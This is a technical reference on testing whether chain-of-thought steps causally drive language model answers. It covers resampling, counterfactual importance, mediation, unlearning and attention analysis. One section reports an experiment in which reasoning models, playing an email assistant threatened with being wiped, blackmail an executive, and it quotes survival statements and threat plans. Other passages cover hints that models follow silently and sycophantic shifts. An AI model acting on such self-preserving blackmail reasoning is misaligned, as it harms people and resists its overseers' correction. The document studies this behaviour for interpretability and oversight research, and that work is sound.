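The same method can show how a hint affects the steps that follow. Du and colleagues took 100 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing ones where most readers thought the writer was in the wrong. They asked Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, for its verdict on each post, then asked again with an added line that reported an expert's view in the writer's favour and invited the model's own opinion.

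The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without this cue to 15% with it. The model sided with the author in 37 cases without the cue and in 95 with it. Consequential steps also became rarer in the 37 cases where the verdict was the same both times, so changed answers don't fully explain the drop.

Du and colleagues suggest that the cue often determines the answer before the reasoning begins. When the chance of the final answer starts close to 1, the steps can hardly raise it. The reasoning may still have an influence, though. In the test by Macar and colleagues described earlier, traces written with a professor's hint in the prompt raised the chance of the hinted answer even after the hint was removed. So a trace can carry a hint's influence even if each step has an advantage near zero while the hint remains in the prompt.

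### Required steps with no advantage

Suppose a model has to evaluate "(true and false) or false", and writes that the part in brackets is false. The final answer depends on that value, and the model might well have answered wrongly if it had written "true" instead. But a strong model gets such expressions right almost every time, so its chance of success is close to 1 both before and after the step, and the step's advantage is about zero. This is the Boolean case from Du and colleagues mentioned in the first section. They don't regard the zero as a fault, since an observer learns nothing new from the step about what the model's final answer will be.

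The counterfactual difference is also zero if the model succeeds in every rollout from before the step, even though a counterfactual measure seems better suited to this case because it replaces the original step with a different one. Every replacement the model samples leads to the right answer, and the step is necessary only in comparison with a mistake that the model doesn't make.

The two measures give very different results when the model makes the mistake only occasionally. Suppose it writes the wrong value 1% of the time and always fails when it does. Its chance of success is 0.99 before the correct step and 1 after it, so the advantage is only 0.01. Dividing that by the 0.01 probability of the mistake gives a counterfactual difference of 1, the largest possible. But a hundred rollouts would contain only about one such mistake, so the estimate would be too noisy to be much use. For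 steps that a model nearly always gets right, an experimenter has to insert the wrong value by hand, as in the previous section.

### When a removed idea comes back

As noted earlier, an idea that the model drops at one point may return later in the trace. Macar and colleagues measure this with a score called resilience:

1. Resample the trace from the position of the chosen sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest to it in meaning.
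3. If the two are similar enough, count one round, move to the new sentence and resample from there.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears, or after a set number of rounds.

Resilience is the number of rounds that the idea survives. Macar and colleagues then compute a stricter form of counterfactual importance, using only rollouts in which the idea never returns:

D( p(A′ | T<sub>j</sub> ≉ S<sub>i</sub> for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ).

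Macar and colleagues call this measure counterfactual++ importance. They applied it to a scenario in which a model plays an AI assistant that manages a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive will wipe the assistant at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. For each of four open reasoning models, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence.

Models in this scenario often write sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which look like a motive for the blackmail. These sentences had the lowest resilience of any kind, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was also very small (a KL divergence of about 0.001–0.003), and inserting more of them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence.

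Plans score high partly because of how the measure is defined. A rollout that never again contains anything like "I will email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair" is unlikely to end in blackmail, because writing the threat usually involves stating something similar. The result for survival sentences doesn't have this problem, since a model could blackmail someone without mentioning its survival.

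That result is good evidence that stating the motive makes little difference to what these models do next, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the motive itself. The emails about the wipe stay in the prompt whichever sentences the experimenter removes, and the prompt also tells the model to consider what its situation means for its ability to pursue its goals. A model could respond to the threat of being wiped without writing that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such internal reasons, and describe the finding as a null result.

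### Replacements the model would have written

An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Macar and colleagues compared the two by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing. These expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, mentioned consequences, suggested a pause, questioned the plan or proposed an alternative. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from another model's trace or a different trace by the same model. The researchers got the on-policy sentences by sampling many possible next sentences from the model and keeping those with the intended meaning.

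Off-policy insertions mostly had little effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. On-policy insertions had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar at the most important positions in the trace and at random ones.

Macar and colleagues also looked at the text immediately around each insertion, to see whether the model simply carried on as before:

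| Source of the inserted sentence | Ignored, blackmail | Ignored, whistleblowing | Ignored, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored off-policy sentences about a quarter of the time, more than twice as often as resampled ones. But off-policy sentences changed the immediate plan 62–65% of the time, close to the 67% for resampled sentences. Since the off-policy sentences hardly changed the final outcome, the models must often have returned to their original plan later. An experimenter who looked only at the next few lines would have overestimated the effect of these edits, and the outcome alone would not have shown that the models reacted at all.

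On MATH problems, however, the models ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. So the advice to prefer on-policy changes has good support for decisions like these, but not yet for arithmetic, which most of the studies in this reference use.

Even in the decision tasks, the on-policy sentences may have worked better for more than one reason. They fit the model's style, but they also tend to refer to the particular plan under discussion, unlike a generic sentence such as "But I'm not sure". On-policy sentences may also be easiest to find where the model was already close to changing course. In a further test, an automated agent with access to the model's token probabilities chose the sentences to insert. These still had smaller effects than resampled ones, so a sentence's probability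 alone doesn't explain the difference.

Recognising tampering doesn't seem to be why models ignore edits. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered half of the traces in a set and asked four recent open models whether each trace had been changed. Accuracy was often at chance and otherwise only slightly above it, even when the last half of the trace was missing. It was at chance when the models weren't warned that changes were possible. The models did no better with their own traces than with those of other models. They were much better at finding an irrelevant inserted step once they knew there was one, with success rates of 42.5–89.5% on MMLU-Pro. These results don't show that edits go entirely unnoticed, because a model can correct a wrong number without suspecting that someone else put it there.

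### One answer and the distribution of answers

Resampling measures how a step changes the chances of different answers. It can't fully determine whether the answer in a single trace would have been different without that step, because each rollout changes the random draws that follow as well as the step.

Resampling can narrow down the chance that a particular trace needed a step. In the pens example, 90 of 100 rollouts with step 1 reach 29, but only about 40 of 100 would with a different step in its place. Replacing the step would therefore lose at least 50 of the 90 successes, because only 40 rollouts would still succeed, and at most 60, because only 60 would fail. So if a trace contains step 1 and ends at 29, the chance that it needed the step is between 50/90 and 60/90, or roughly 56–67%. This chance is the probability of necessity from the first section, and better sampling wouldn't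 narrow the range to a single number.

A single sampled answer can also differ from the model's most likely answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tracked answer distributions in sixteen open models. They call a trace a "fragile success" if it ends correctly even though the right answer wasn't the most likely one at the end. A "stochastic miss" is a wrong answer when the right one was most likely. In both cases, the steps may have moved the model towards one answer while sampling happened to produce another.

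Later corrections create a similar difficulty. If the model writes a wrong product and nearly always fixes it, the wrong step will have little total effect. The correction might be essential to the answer but still score low, because the model was almost certain to make it. Bogdan and colleagues did not formally examine error correction, and the resilience score covers only ideas that return in similar words.

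The computation required limits how far researchers can check any of this. A trace of average length in the Bogdan study has 144 sentences, so sampling 100 rollouts for each sentence takes more than 14,000 rollouts. Macar and colleagues used fewer rollouts per sentence when they studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview job applicants. They generated 500 traces for each version of eight CVs, sampled only one rollout from each sentence, and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. Reminders that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the rate of "yes" decisions by up to 7.5 percentage points. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. These averages describe the typical effect of a kind of sentence across many traces, and the effect in any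 one trace may be quite different.

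## Separating the effect of the written steps from the effect of the question

The tests so far change the chain and leave the question alone. Changing the question, for example by adding a hint, can also change the answer, in two ways. The hint may change what the model writes in the chain, which may then change the answer. The hint may also affect the answer directly, because the question is still in the context when the model answers. Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of the effect occurs in each way. It treats the hint as the cause, the answer as the outcome, and the chain as the mediator, through which part of the effect passes.

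Here, "direct effect" means the effect of a hint on the answer that bypasses the whole chain, rather than just the later steps, as in the single-step case.

### Crossing two prompts with two chains

Suppose we add a line to the pens question: "A professor thinks the answer is 31." The procedure is:

1. Give the model the plain question x and save its chain c.
2. Give it the hinted question x<sub>h</sub> and save its chain c<sub>h</sub>.
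3. Place each chain after each prompt, which makes four combinations, and cue the model to answer.
4. Record the probability of the hinted answer in each combination.
5. Repeat for many questions and average the results.

Here are invented probabilities of the answer 31:

| | Chain written without the hint | Chain written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.35 | 0.80 |

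Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model reads prompt x followed by chain c, and let E be the average over questions. Then

- total effect = E[p(x<sub>h</sub>, c<sub>h</sub>) − p(x, c)]
- natural direct effect = E[p(x<sub>h</sub>, c) − p(x, c)]
- natural indirect effect = E[p(x, c<sub>h</sub>) − p(x, c)].

"Natural" means that the model wrote each chain in response to one of the two prompts. In the example, the total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, the direct effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, and the indirect effect is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

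The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.05 of the total. This remainder is the interaction between the prompt and the chain:

0.80 − 0.35 − 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.05.

The hinted chain raises the probability of 31 by 0.40 when the prompt has no hint and by 0.45 when it has one. The extra 0.05 is an interaction between the hint and the chain. For instance, the model might accept a doubtful subtraction slightly more readily when a professor agrees with the result. The share of the total effect that passes through the chain is 0.40 / 0.70 = 57% without the interaction and 0.45 / 0.70 = 64% with it.

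Interactions can be much larger than this. If the four probabilities were 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, the total effect would be 0.70, but the direct and indirect effects would both be zero because the hint and the chain would work only together. If the probabilities were 0.10, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80, the direct and indirect effects would both be 0.70, and the interaction would be −0.70. This is overdetermination again, because either the hint or the chain alone would raise the probability to 0.80. Readers can tell these cases apart if a study publishes all four averages.

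#### Assumptions

In medicine or economics, the main difficulty with mediation analysis is that a hidden factor may influence both the mediator and the outcome. Experiments on language models mostly avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which chain follows which prompt, but they still rely on several other assumptions.

The two prompts should differ only in the hint, and the chains should be typical of what the model writes after each prompt. A single chain may be atypical, so it is safer to sample several per prompt and average the results.

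This method also limits the indirect effect to the hint's influence through the text of the chain. When a model writes a chain after a hint, its internal activations at each word can contain information from the hint, even if the words don't. When the experimenter moves the chain to the plain prompt, the model recomputes those activations without the hint. Any influence that passed only through the activations therefore counts as part of the direct effect or the interaction.

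Finally, the model has to treat the crossed combinations as it would an ordinary prompt and chain. This assumption can fail badly when the cause is a change to the question itself. If one version of the pens question has 3 boxes and the other has 4, the second chain will multiply 4 by 12. That chain is plainly wrong when it follows the first question, so the model may ignore it and start again. The experiment would then show a small indirect effect even if the model relies heavily on chains that fit the question.

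Using hints causes fewer problems because the question stays the same. But a chain containing "I agree with the professor" would still look odd after a prompt that doesn't mention one.

### Changed questions and twelve models

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) applied mediation analysis to chains of thought by changing the question. They used GPT-4 to rewrite questions from GSM8K, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts) and a causal understanding task, then discarded the poor rewrites by hand. For example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became a question about Neptune, who, like Poseidon, is a god of the sea.

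They measured effects by the fall in accuracy, in percentage points. The indirect effect is the fall when the original question comes with the chain for the changed question. The direct effect is the fall when the changed question comes with the original chain. These are the results for two models reading chains that they had written themselves:

| Task | Model | Accuracy with chain | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
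|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | ChatGPT | 69.2% | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4 | 93.5% | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K | ChatGPT | 70.1% | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | ChatGPT | 58.8% | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| Causal understanding | GPT-4 | 72.5% | 29.1 | 48.0 |

GPT-4's low indirect effect on GSM8K illustrates the problem with mismatched chains. Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 often judged the substituted steps to be wrong and then wrote correct ones. They describe a model as unfaithful when it doesn't reliably use the steps it is given, but here following the steps would have meant solving the wrong problem.

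They also gave all twelve models chains written by GPT-4 and called the results controlled effects. On GSM8K, the indirect effect ranged from 1.4 points for Llama-2-7B-Chat to 62.6 for GPT-3.5-Instruct. ChatGPT's indirect effect on StrategyQA was 15.3 with its own chains but only 2.6 with GPT-4's, while on GSM8K it barely changed (56.3 and 57.8). Macar and colleagues later found that inserted sentences also had less influence on decisions when they came from another model.

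Paul and colleagues' results don't consistently support their suggestion that training on human feedback may discourage models from using their reasoning. They based this suggestion on the direct effect exceeding the indirect effect in models trained this way, but on GSM8K the indirect effect was much larger in two of the three, ChatGPT and Stable Vicuna.

They also report that the indirect effect was smaller on longer problems. For Llama-3-70B, it was 67 points on problems with two steps and 37.5 on problems with six. But accuracy can't fall by more than its starting value, and it probably starts lower on longer problems, so this is weak evidence that models rely less on long chains.

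#### Training a model to follow its chain

The same paper introduced a training method called FRODO, which uses two small models. The first learns to write chains, and its training rewards correct chains over irrelevant ones and over counterfactual ones, which lead to a different answer. The second learns to answer from a chain. Its training has three parts:

- give the right answer when the chain is correct
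- give the corresponding wrong answer when the chain is counterfactual
- prefer the right answer more strongly after a correct chain than after a counterfactual one.

In models with 770 million parameters, FRODO raised accuracy on StrategyQA to 68.4%, compared with 63.6% for ordinary training on chains. With 3 billion parameters, the indirect effect rose from 32.2 to 39.9 points. When Paul and colleagues left out the second part of the training, the indirect effect was only 34.6 points.

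That part explicitly trains the model to follow a bad chain to a bad answer. The chain then predicts the model's answer better, but the model no longer does the kind of checking that GPT-4 did on GSM8K. So a larger indirect effect is an improvement only if the chain is sound.

### Hints that the chain never mentions

Zaman and Srivastava used mediation to re-examine the hint studies described at the start of this reference. The hints were a professor's opinion, the answer in a block of metadata, or black squares marking an option. When the hint was black squares, the worked examples in the prompt also had them next to the right answers. The questions came from OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy and StrategyQA.

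They first confirmed the usual result. In three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the chains that accompanied a switch to the hinted answer did not acknowledge the hint. They then ran the four-cell procedure on chains that contained no hint-related words. Using these chains also reduces the problem of fit, because a chain that never mentions the professor reads naturally after the plain question.

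With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three question sets. The balance between the two routes varied:

- Gemma-3-4B had a larger direct effect on OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy.
- Llama-3-8B had a larger indirect effect on OpenBookQA and StrategyQA.
- The metadata hint mostly acted directly, and the black squares mostly acted through the chain.
- For Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, so the chains it wrote after the hint made the hinted answer less likely when they followed the plain question.

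Some of these comparisons rest on little data. Llama-3-8B often wrote an empty or broken chain after a hint. In another of the paper's tests, only 24 of the model's 175 chains on OpenBookQA and 16 of its 150 on StrategyQA were usable. The black squares changed few answers. For Gemma on OpenBookQA, they changed 27 of 500, while the metadata hint changed 488.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that the hinted chains lowered the combined probability of the other options, and concluded that chains can work by suppressing alternatives. The drop is mostly not a separate finding, because probabilities sum to one, so when one option rises the others usually have to fall.

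A further test kept the hint in the prompt but replaced the whole chain with three dots. Gemma's answer changed in 531 of 1,181 cases on ARC-Easy and in none of 83 on StrategyQA. So on StrategyQA, the hint was enough to produce the hinted answer without the chain, though a chain can have an indirect effect even when it isn't needed.

#### From "not mentioned" to "not used"

In the mediation results, chains that never mentioned the hint still made the hinted answer more likely. Some readers of the hint studies inferred that the hint settles the answer before such a chain is written, so the chain has no effect on it, but this doesn't follow from the omission.

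In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the model saw a hint and then took "electrical path" to mean a physical path that must stay free of obstacles, which favoured the hinted option. In other examples, the chain written after the hint contained a false statement or skipped options that the chain written without it had considered.

The best reply is that, even if all this is true, these chains are still bad explanations. Someone reading about the electrical path would see a poor argument but not the reason the model made it. To an overseer who wants to know what influences a model, a chain that passes on a hidden influence may be worse than a decorative one, because it looks like ordinary reasoning and also changes the answer. The reply is right about oversight, but it concerns whether a chain discloses what influenced the model rather than whether the model uses the chain.

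Some of the indirect effect may also come from the model copying an answer stated in the chain, as in Garcia's tests. Removing such statements before crossing the chains would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many chains omit the hint because they are incomplete summaries. They sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. With the professor's hint, this probability reached nearly 90% for Gemma at k = 16. With the other two hints, it hardly rose for the small models. But if each chain has a fixed chance of mentioning the hint, sampling more chains always makes at least one mention more likely. If 13% of chains mention the hint, the probability that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup> ≈ 89%. If only 0.1% do, it is under 2%. Different rates of mention could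 therefore produce both results, whatever the reason for the omissions.

### Necessary and sufficient steps

Mediation treats the chain as a whole. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency from the first section to find out which steps matter. Let S be the complete chain, y the right answer, and S′ the chain in which a different step replaces step t and the model rewrites everything after it.

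They apply sufficiency to the whole chain and necessity to the single step t, and combine the two as

PNS = P(S produces y and S′ does not).

As with the probability of necessity, sampling alone usually gives only a range for this quantity. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that S always produces y. The first condition is then always true, and

PNS = 1 − P(y | S′).

Suppose the finished pens trace leads to 29 in 95% of runs, and 40% of continuations from a changed step 1 reach 29. The formula gives 0.60. Because the finished trace sometimes fails, the true value could be between 0.55 and 0.60, so the assumption causes an error of at most 0.05. It would matter more for a chain that often fails.

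They use the score to shorten chains:

1. Check that the chain leads to the right answer, and leave it alone if it doesn't.
2. Replace the first step with an alternative and generate several continuations that don't repeat the meaning of the removed text.
3. Have a validation model score each continuation, and subtract the average score from 1.
4. Keep the step if the result is above a threshold, and otherwise drop it.
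5. Move to the next step.

The table gives results for chains by Qwen-2.5-72B, with the same model writing the replacements:

| Task | Tokens before and after | Steps before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 113.8 → 26.6 | 8.1 → 2.0 | 90.0% → 97.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 109.2 → 90.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 69.7% → 74.5% |
| MATH-500 | 281.8 → 169.4 | 9.2 → 5.1 | 82.6% → 87.4% |
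| AIME | 531.3 → 522.7 | 12.5 → 12.3 | 16.7% → 23.3% |

The procedure removed three quarters of the text on GSM8K and almost none on AIME, which fits the earlier findings that models don't need many of the steps they write on easy problems. The rise in accuracy is harder to interpret because the procedure shortens only chains that already lead to the right answer, so shortening alone can't turn a wrong answer into a right one.

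In practice, the score also differs from its definition. The validation model judges whether a continuation is coherent and logical as well as whether it ends correctly. In some runs, a different model wrote the replacements, so those scores partly reflect what that model can do without the step.

Yu and colleagues then trained small models on 1,229 shortened chains. On MATH-500, a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters used 912 tokens per problem after this training, down from 1,442, and its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2%. Training on the unshortened chains left the length about the same and raised accuracy to 81.6%. The removed steps may therefore have been somewhat useful for training, even though they weren't necessary for solving the individual problems.

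### Mediation inside the model

All these interventions change the text. Researchers can also intervene on the model's computation by changing its weights, or its activations while it runs.

#### Activation patching

In activation patching, an experimenter records internal activations in one run and copies them into another. If the second run's output moves towards the first run's, the copied activations carried something that affects the output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) used this method on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 32 simple word problems. In one run the model wrote a chain of thought, and in the other it answered directly. They recorded the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, at every token of the chain and copied them into the direct run just after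 the words "The answer is".

The researchers measured the distance between the two runs' predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that ranges from 0 to about 0.69. Copying one head at a time had no meaningful effect, so for each problem they chose the heads that worked best individually and copied them together.

| Activations copied into the direct run | Average divergence from the run with a chain |
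|---|---|
| None | 0.3865 |
| From the same question's chain | 0.2415 |
| From a different question's chain | 0.2594 |

Copying activations from the same question's chain also recovered an average of 18% of the difference in how strongly the two runs favoured the right answer.

Activations from a chain about a different problem (third row of the table) produced 88% of the reduction in divergence shown in the second row. Most of what the heads carried therefore did not come from working through the particular problem. It may have been something more general, such as a signal that the next token should be a computed number. Dura and colleagues likewise describe the heads as supporting reasoning in general rather than forming a circuit used only for reasoning.

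They also switched the selected heads off. Accuracy with a chain of thought fell from 65.6% to 0%, whereas switching off random heads lowered it to 37.5%. But accuracy on bare sums such as "14 + 312 =" also fell, from 34.4% to 9.4%, so the selected heads do more than support written reasoning.

The method tests the computation that accompanies a chain, and the direct run never contains the chain's text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced the activations at one step, as described in the first section, which gives more specific evidence about single steps.

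#### Unlearning a step

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, change the model's weights. Their test, called FUR, works as follows:

1. Take one step from the model's chain.
2. Train the model briefly to make that step less probable, with a penalty for changing its predictions on other text.
3. Ask the original question again without any chain.
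4. Count the step as faithful if the answer changes.
5. Restore the weights and repeat with the next step.

The whole chain counts as faithful if at least one step does. Zaman and Srivastava ran this test on chains that failed to acknowledge a professor's hint:

| Model | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54 of 83 | 32 of 34 | 47 of 56 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 239 of 711 | 25 of 191 | 0 of 83 |

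Longer chains are more likely to pass the "at least one step" rule by chance. If unlearning each step had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, a chain of ten steps would have about a 40% chance of passing. That accident rate is realistic, since the tuning procedure allows settings that change up to 5% of the model's answers to other questions.

FUR tests the knowledge behind a step, because the model answers without reading the chain. Suppose a chain contains "copper conducts electricity", and unlearning this changes the answer. The model then probably used that knowledge, but it may never have used the sentence. The test even requires that the model give the same answer with and without its chain, so it covers only questions on which the written text made no difference to the answer. It is also a poor fit for steps like "so there are 36 pens", which hold for one problem and aren't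 facts that the model has stored. (A later section compares scores from this kind of test with scores from changing the text.)

#### Interventional step credit

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* adapts the unlearning test to mathematical reasoning by keeping the earlier steps in view. Let h be the question and all the steps before step n:

1. Stop the model after h, make it answer at once, and record the answer a.
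2. Train the model briefly to make step n less probable after h.
3. Give the changed model the same text h and measure how probable it finds the same answer a.

If ℓ is the average log probability of the tokens in a, the credit for step n is

credit = | ℓ<sub>original</sub>(a | h) − ℓ<sub>changed</sub>(a | h) |.

For step 2 of the pens trace, h consists of the question and "3 times 12 is 36". If the model answers 29 at that point, and unlearning "So there are 36 pens" lowers the average log probability of 29 from −0.1 to −0.9, the step's credit is 0.8. The method never regenerates the later text, so the model can't compensate by writing something different.

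The experiments used two distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Unlearning a high-credit step changed the models' answers much more often than unlearning a low-credit one, after subtracting the changes caused by sampling alone. On 25 unrelated problems, accuracy was similar after both kinds of unlearning, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the difference. In a separate test on 50 correct traces, deleting the lowest-credit steps preserved accuracy better than deleting the steps that scored lowest on attention or uncertainty.

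The researchers also used the scores in training to discourage low-credit steps and protect high-credit ones. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's average response fell from 6,557 tokens to 2,491, while its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.9%. Much of this improvement came from the general reward for short correct answers, since a method with such a reward but no step scores reached 73.7% with 4,233 tokens. For the smaller model, a method based on attention produced slightly shorter responses, but its accuracy was about one percentage point lower.

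The credit measures the effect of the computation behind a step rather than its text, since step n is not in the context when the model answers. The recorded answer is the one the model would give before writing the step. Early in a hard problem, this may be a wrong guess. The credit then shows how much the step's computation changes the probability of that guess, but not whether it raises or lowers it, because the formula takes the absolute value. A step that corrects an earlier mistake could have high credit because unlearning it makes the mistaken answer more probable, or low credit because the computation behind the correction was not yet affecting the model's answer.

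## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

The methods described so far all change something and run the model again. Attention weights need no intervention, because the model computes them whenever it reads a text. If most of the weight falls on step 2 of the pens trace when the model writes 29, that might suggest the answer relied on step 2. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether this kind of inference is valid, mostly using small text classifiers.

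### What one weight measures

A transformer represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has several attention heads. For token i, a head adds up information from that token and the ones before it:

y<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j≤i</sub> α<sub>ij</sub> f(x<sub>j</sub>), with α<sub>ij</sub> = exp(s<sub>ij</sub>) / Σ<sub>n≤i</sub> exp(s<sub>in</sub>) and s<sub>ij</sub> = q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub> / √d.

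Here x<sub>j</sub> is the vector of token j as it enters the layer, and f(x<sub>j</sub>) is the value vector, the transformed version that the head passes on. The head also computes a query q<sub>i</sub> from token i and a key k<sub>j</sub> from token j, each with d numbers, and their product gives the score s<sub>ij</sub>. The weights α<sub>ij</sub> add up to 1 over j, so each weight is a share in one sum, in one head of one layer. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, has 16 layers of 32 heads, so it computes 512 weights for each pair of tokens.

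Each token's contribution to the sum depends on the length of its value vector as well as its weight. A weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 on one of length 2 contributes 0.4. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore measured the length of the weighted vectors in BERT, an early transformer. BERT gives very large weights to the separator tokens between passages, but these tokens contributed little because their value vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

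Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model, using sentences where human annotators had marked which words correspond. In the best layer, choosing the source word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the one with the longest weighted vector gave 25.0%. The rates averaged over all layers were 68.5% and 60.4%. Including the vector's length reduced the error, but the choice of layer mattered much more.

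In current models, the first token of a text often receives a large share of attention, regardless of which token it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that, across five open-weight models, the first token's value vector was typically 3–10 times shorter than others in the same head.

Direction matters too, since two long vectors can cancel out. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three factors:

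c<sub>ij</sub> = α<sub>ij</sub> × (‖f(x<sub>j</sub>)‖ / ‖y<sub>i</sub>‖) × cos θ,

where ‖·‖ is a vector's length and θ is the angle between the value vector and the head's output. Here is an invented example in which all the vectors lie along one line, so a sign is enough to show direction:

| Token | Weight | Value vector | Weighted vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the text | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
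| "36" | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.54 |
| "12" | 0.2 | −1 | −0.20 | −0.77 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.26 | 1.00 |

Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens by several such measures in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the text, which included grade-school mathematics problems. At every removal rate, contribution weights identified the important tokens best and raw attention weights did worst. The comparison excluded attention sinks, which can matter despite their small contribution because their vectors tend to oppose those of other tokens and so suppress weak signals.

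### Mixing across layers

A weight in a late layer applies to a position in the text, and the vector there no longer represents only the original word. In the pens trace, the early layers may already have added information about the 3 and the 12 to the vector at "36". A later head that attends to "36" would then receive that information too.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace weights back to the input. Let W<sub>l</sub> be the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over its heads. Each layer also adds the token's own vector to the attention output, so they mix in the identity matrix I and then multiply through the L layers:

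A<sub>l</sub> = 0.5 W<sub>l</sub> + 0.5 I, and rollout = A<sub>L</sub> ⋯ A<sub>2</sub> A<sub>1</sub>.

Suppose that in layer 1 the token "36" has an attention weight of 0.8 on "12" and 0.2 on itself, while the last token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the last token has a weight of 0.6 on "36" and 0.4 on itself. Mixing in the identity matrix halves the 0.8 to 0.4 and the 0.6 to 0.3. Rollout then assigns "12" a share of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 in the last token, although the last token never attended to "12" directly.

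Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a sentence's next verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn and ranked the words by how much the prediction changed. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw weights in the last layer and 0.71 with rollout. On a larger model trained to classify sentiment, they compared both methods with gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a word's input vector changes slightly. The correlations were 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout, so rollout's high correlation in the first test may be specific to the small model and its simple task.

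Attention rollout corrects only for the mixing of information between tokens across layers. It ignores the length and direction of the value vectors and the computation between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not an exact account of the model's internal states.

Attention rollout is also biased in models that write from left to right. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share of attention that reaches it stays there, and more accumulates with every layer. Abnar and Zuidema had tested models that read in both directions and warned that rollout would need adjusting for this reason. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model and scored how well it located relevant text in a reading-comprehension benchmark. Rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, compared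 with 73.7 for a method that alters attention and measures the effect on the output.

### The debate over text classifiers

The best-known experiments used simpler networks with a single attention layer. A recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. Each state can carry information from anywhere in the text. The attention layer takes a weighted sum of these states, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction.

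#### Correlations and alternative weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which record the change in the output when the experimenter removes one word. Kendall's τ, the measure of agreement here, is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Where a task has two classes, the table gives both values:

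| Task | Recurrent, gradients | Recurrent, leave-one-out | Word by word, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (topic) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Anaemia (hospital records) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| bAbI task 2 (questions needing two facts) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

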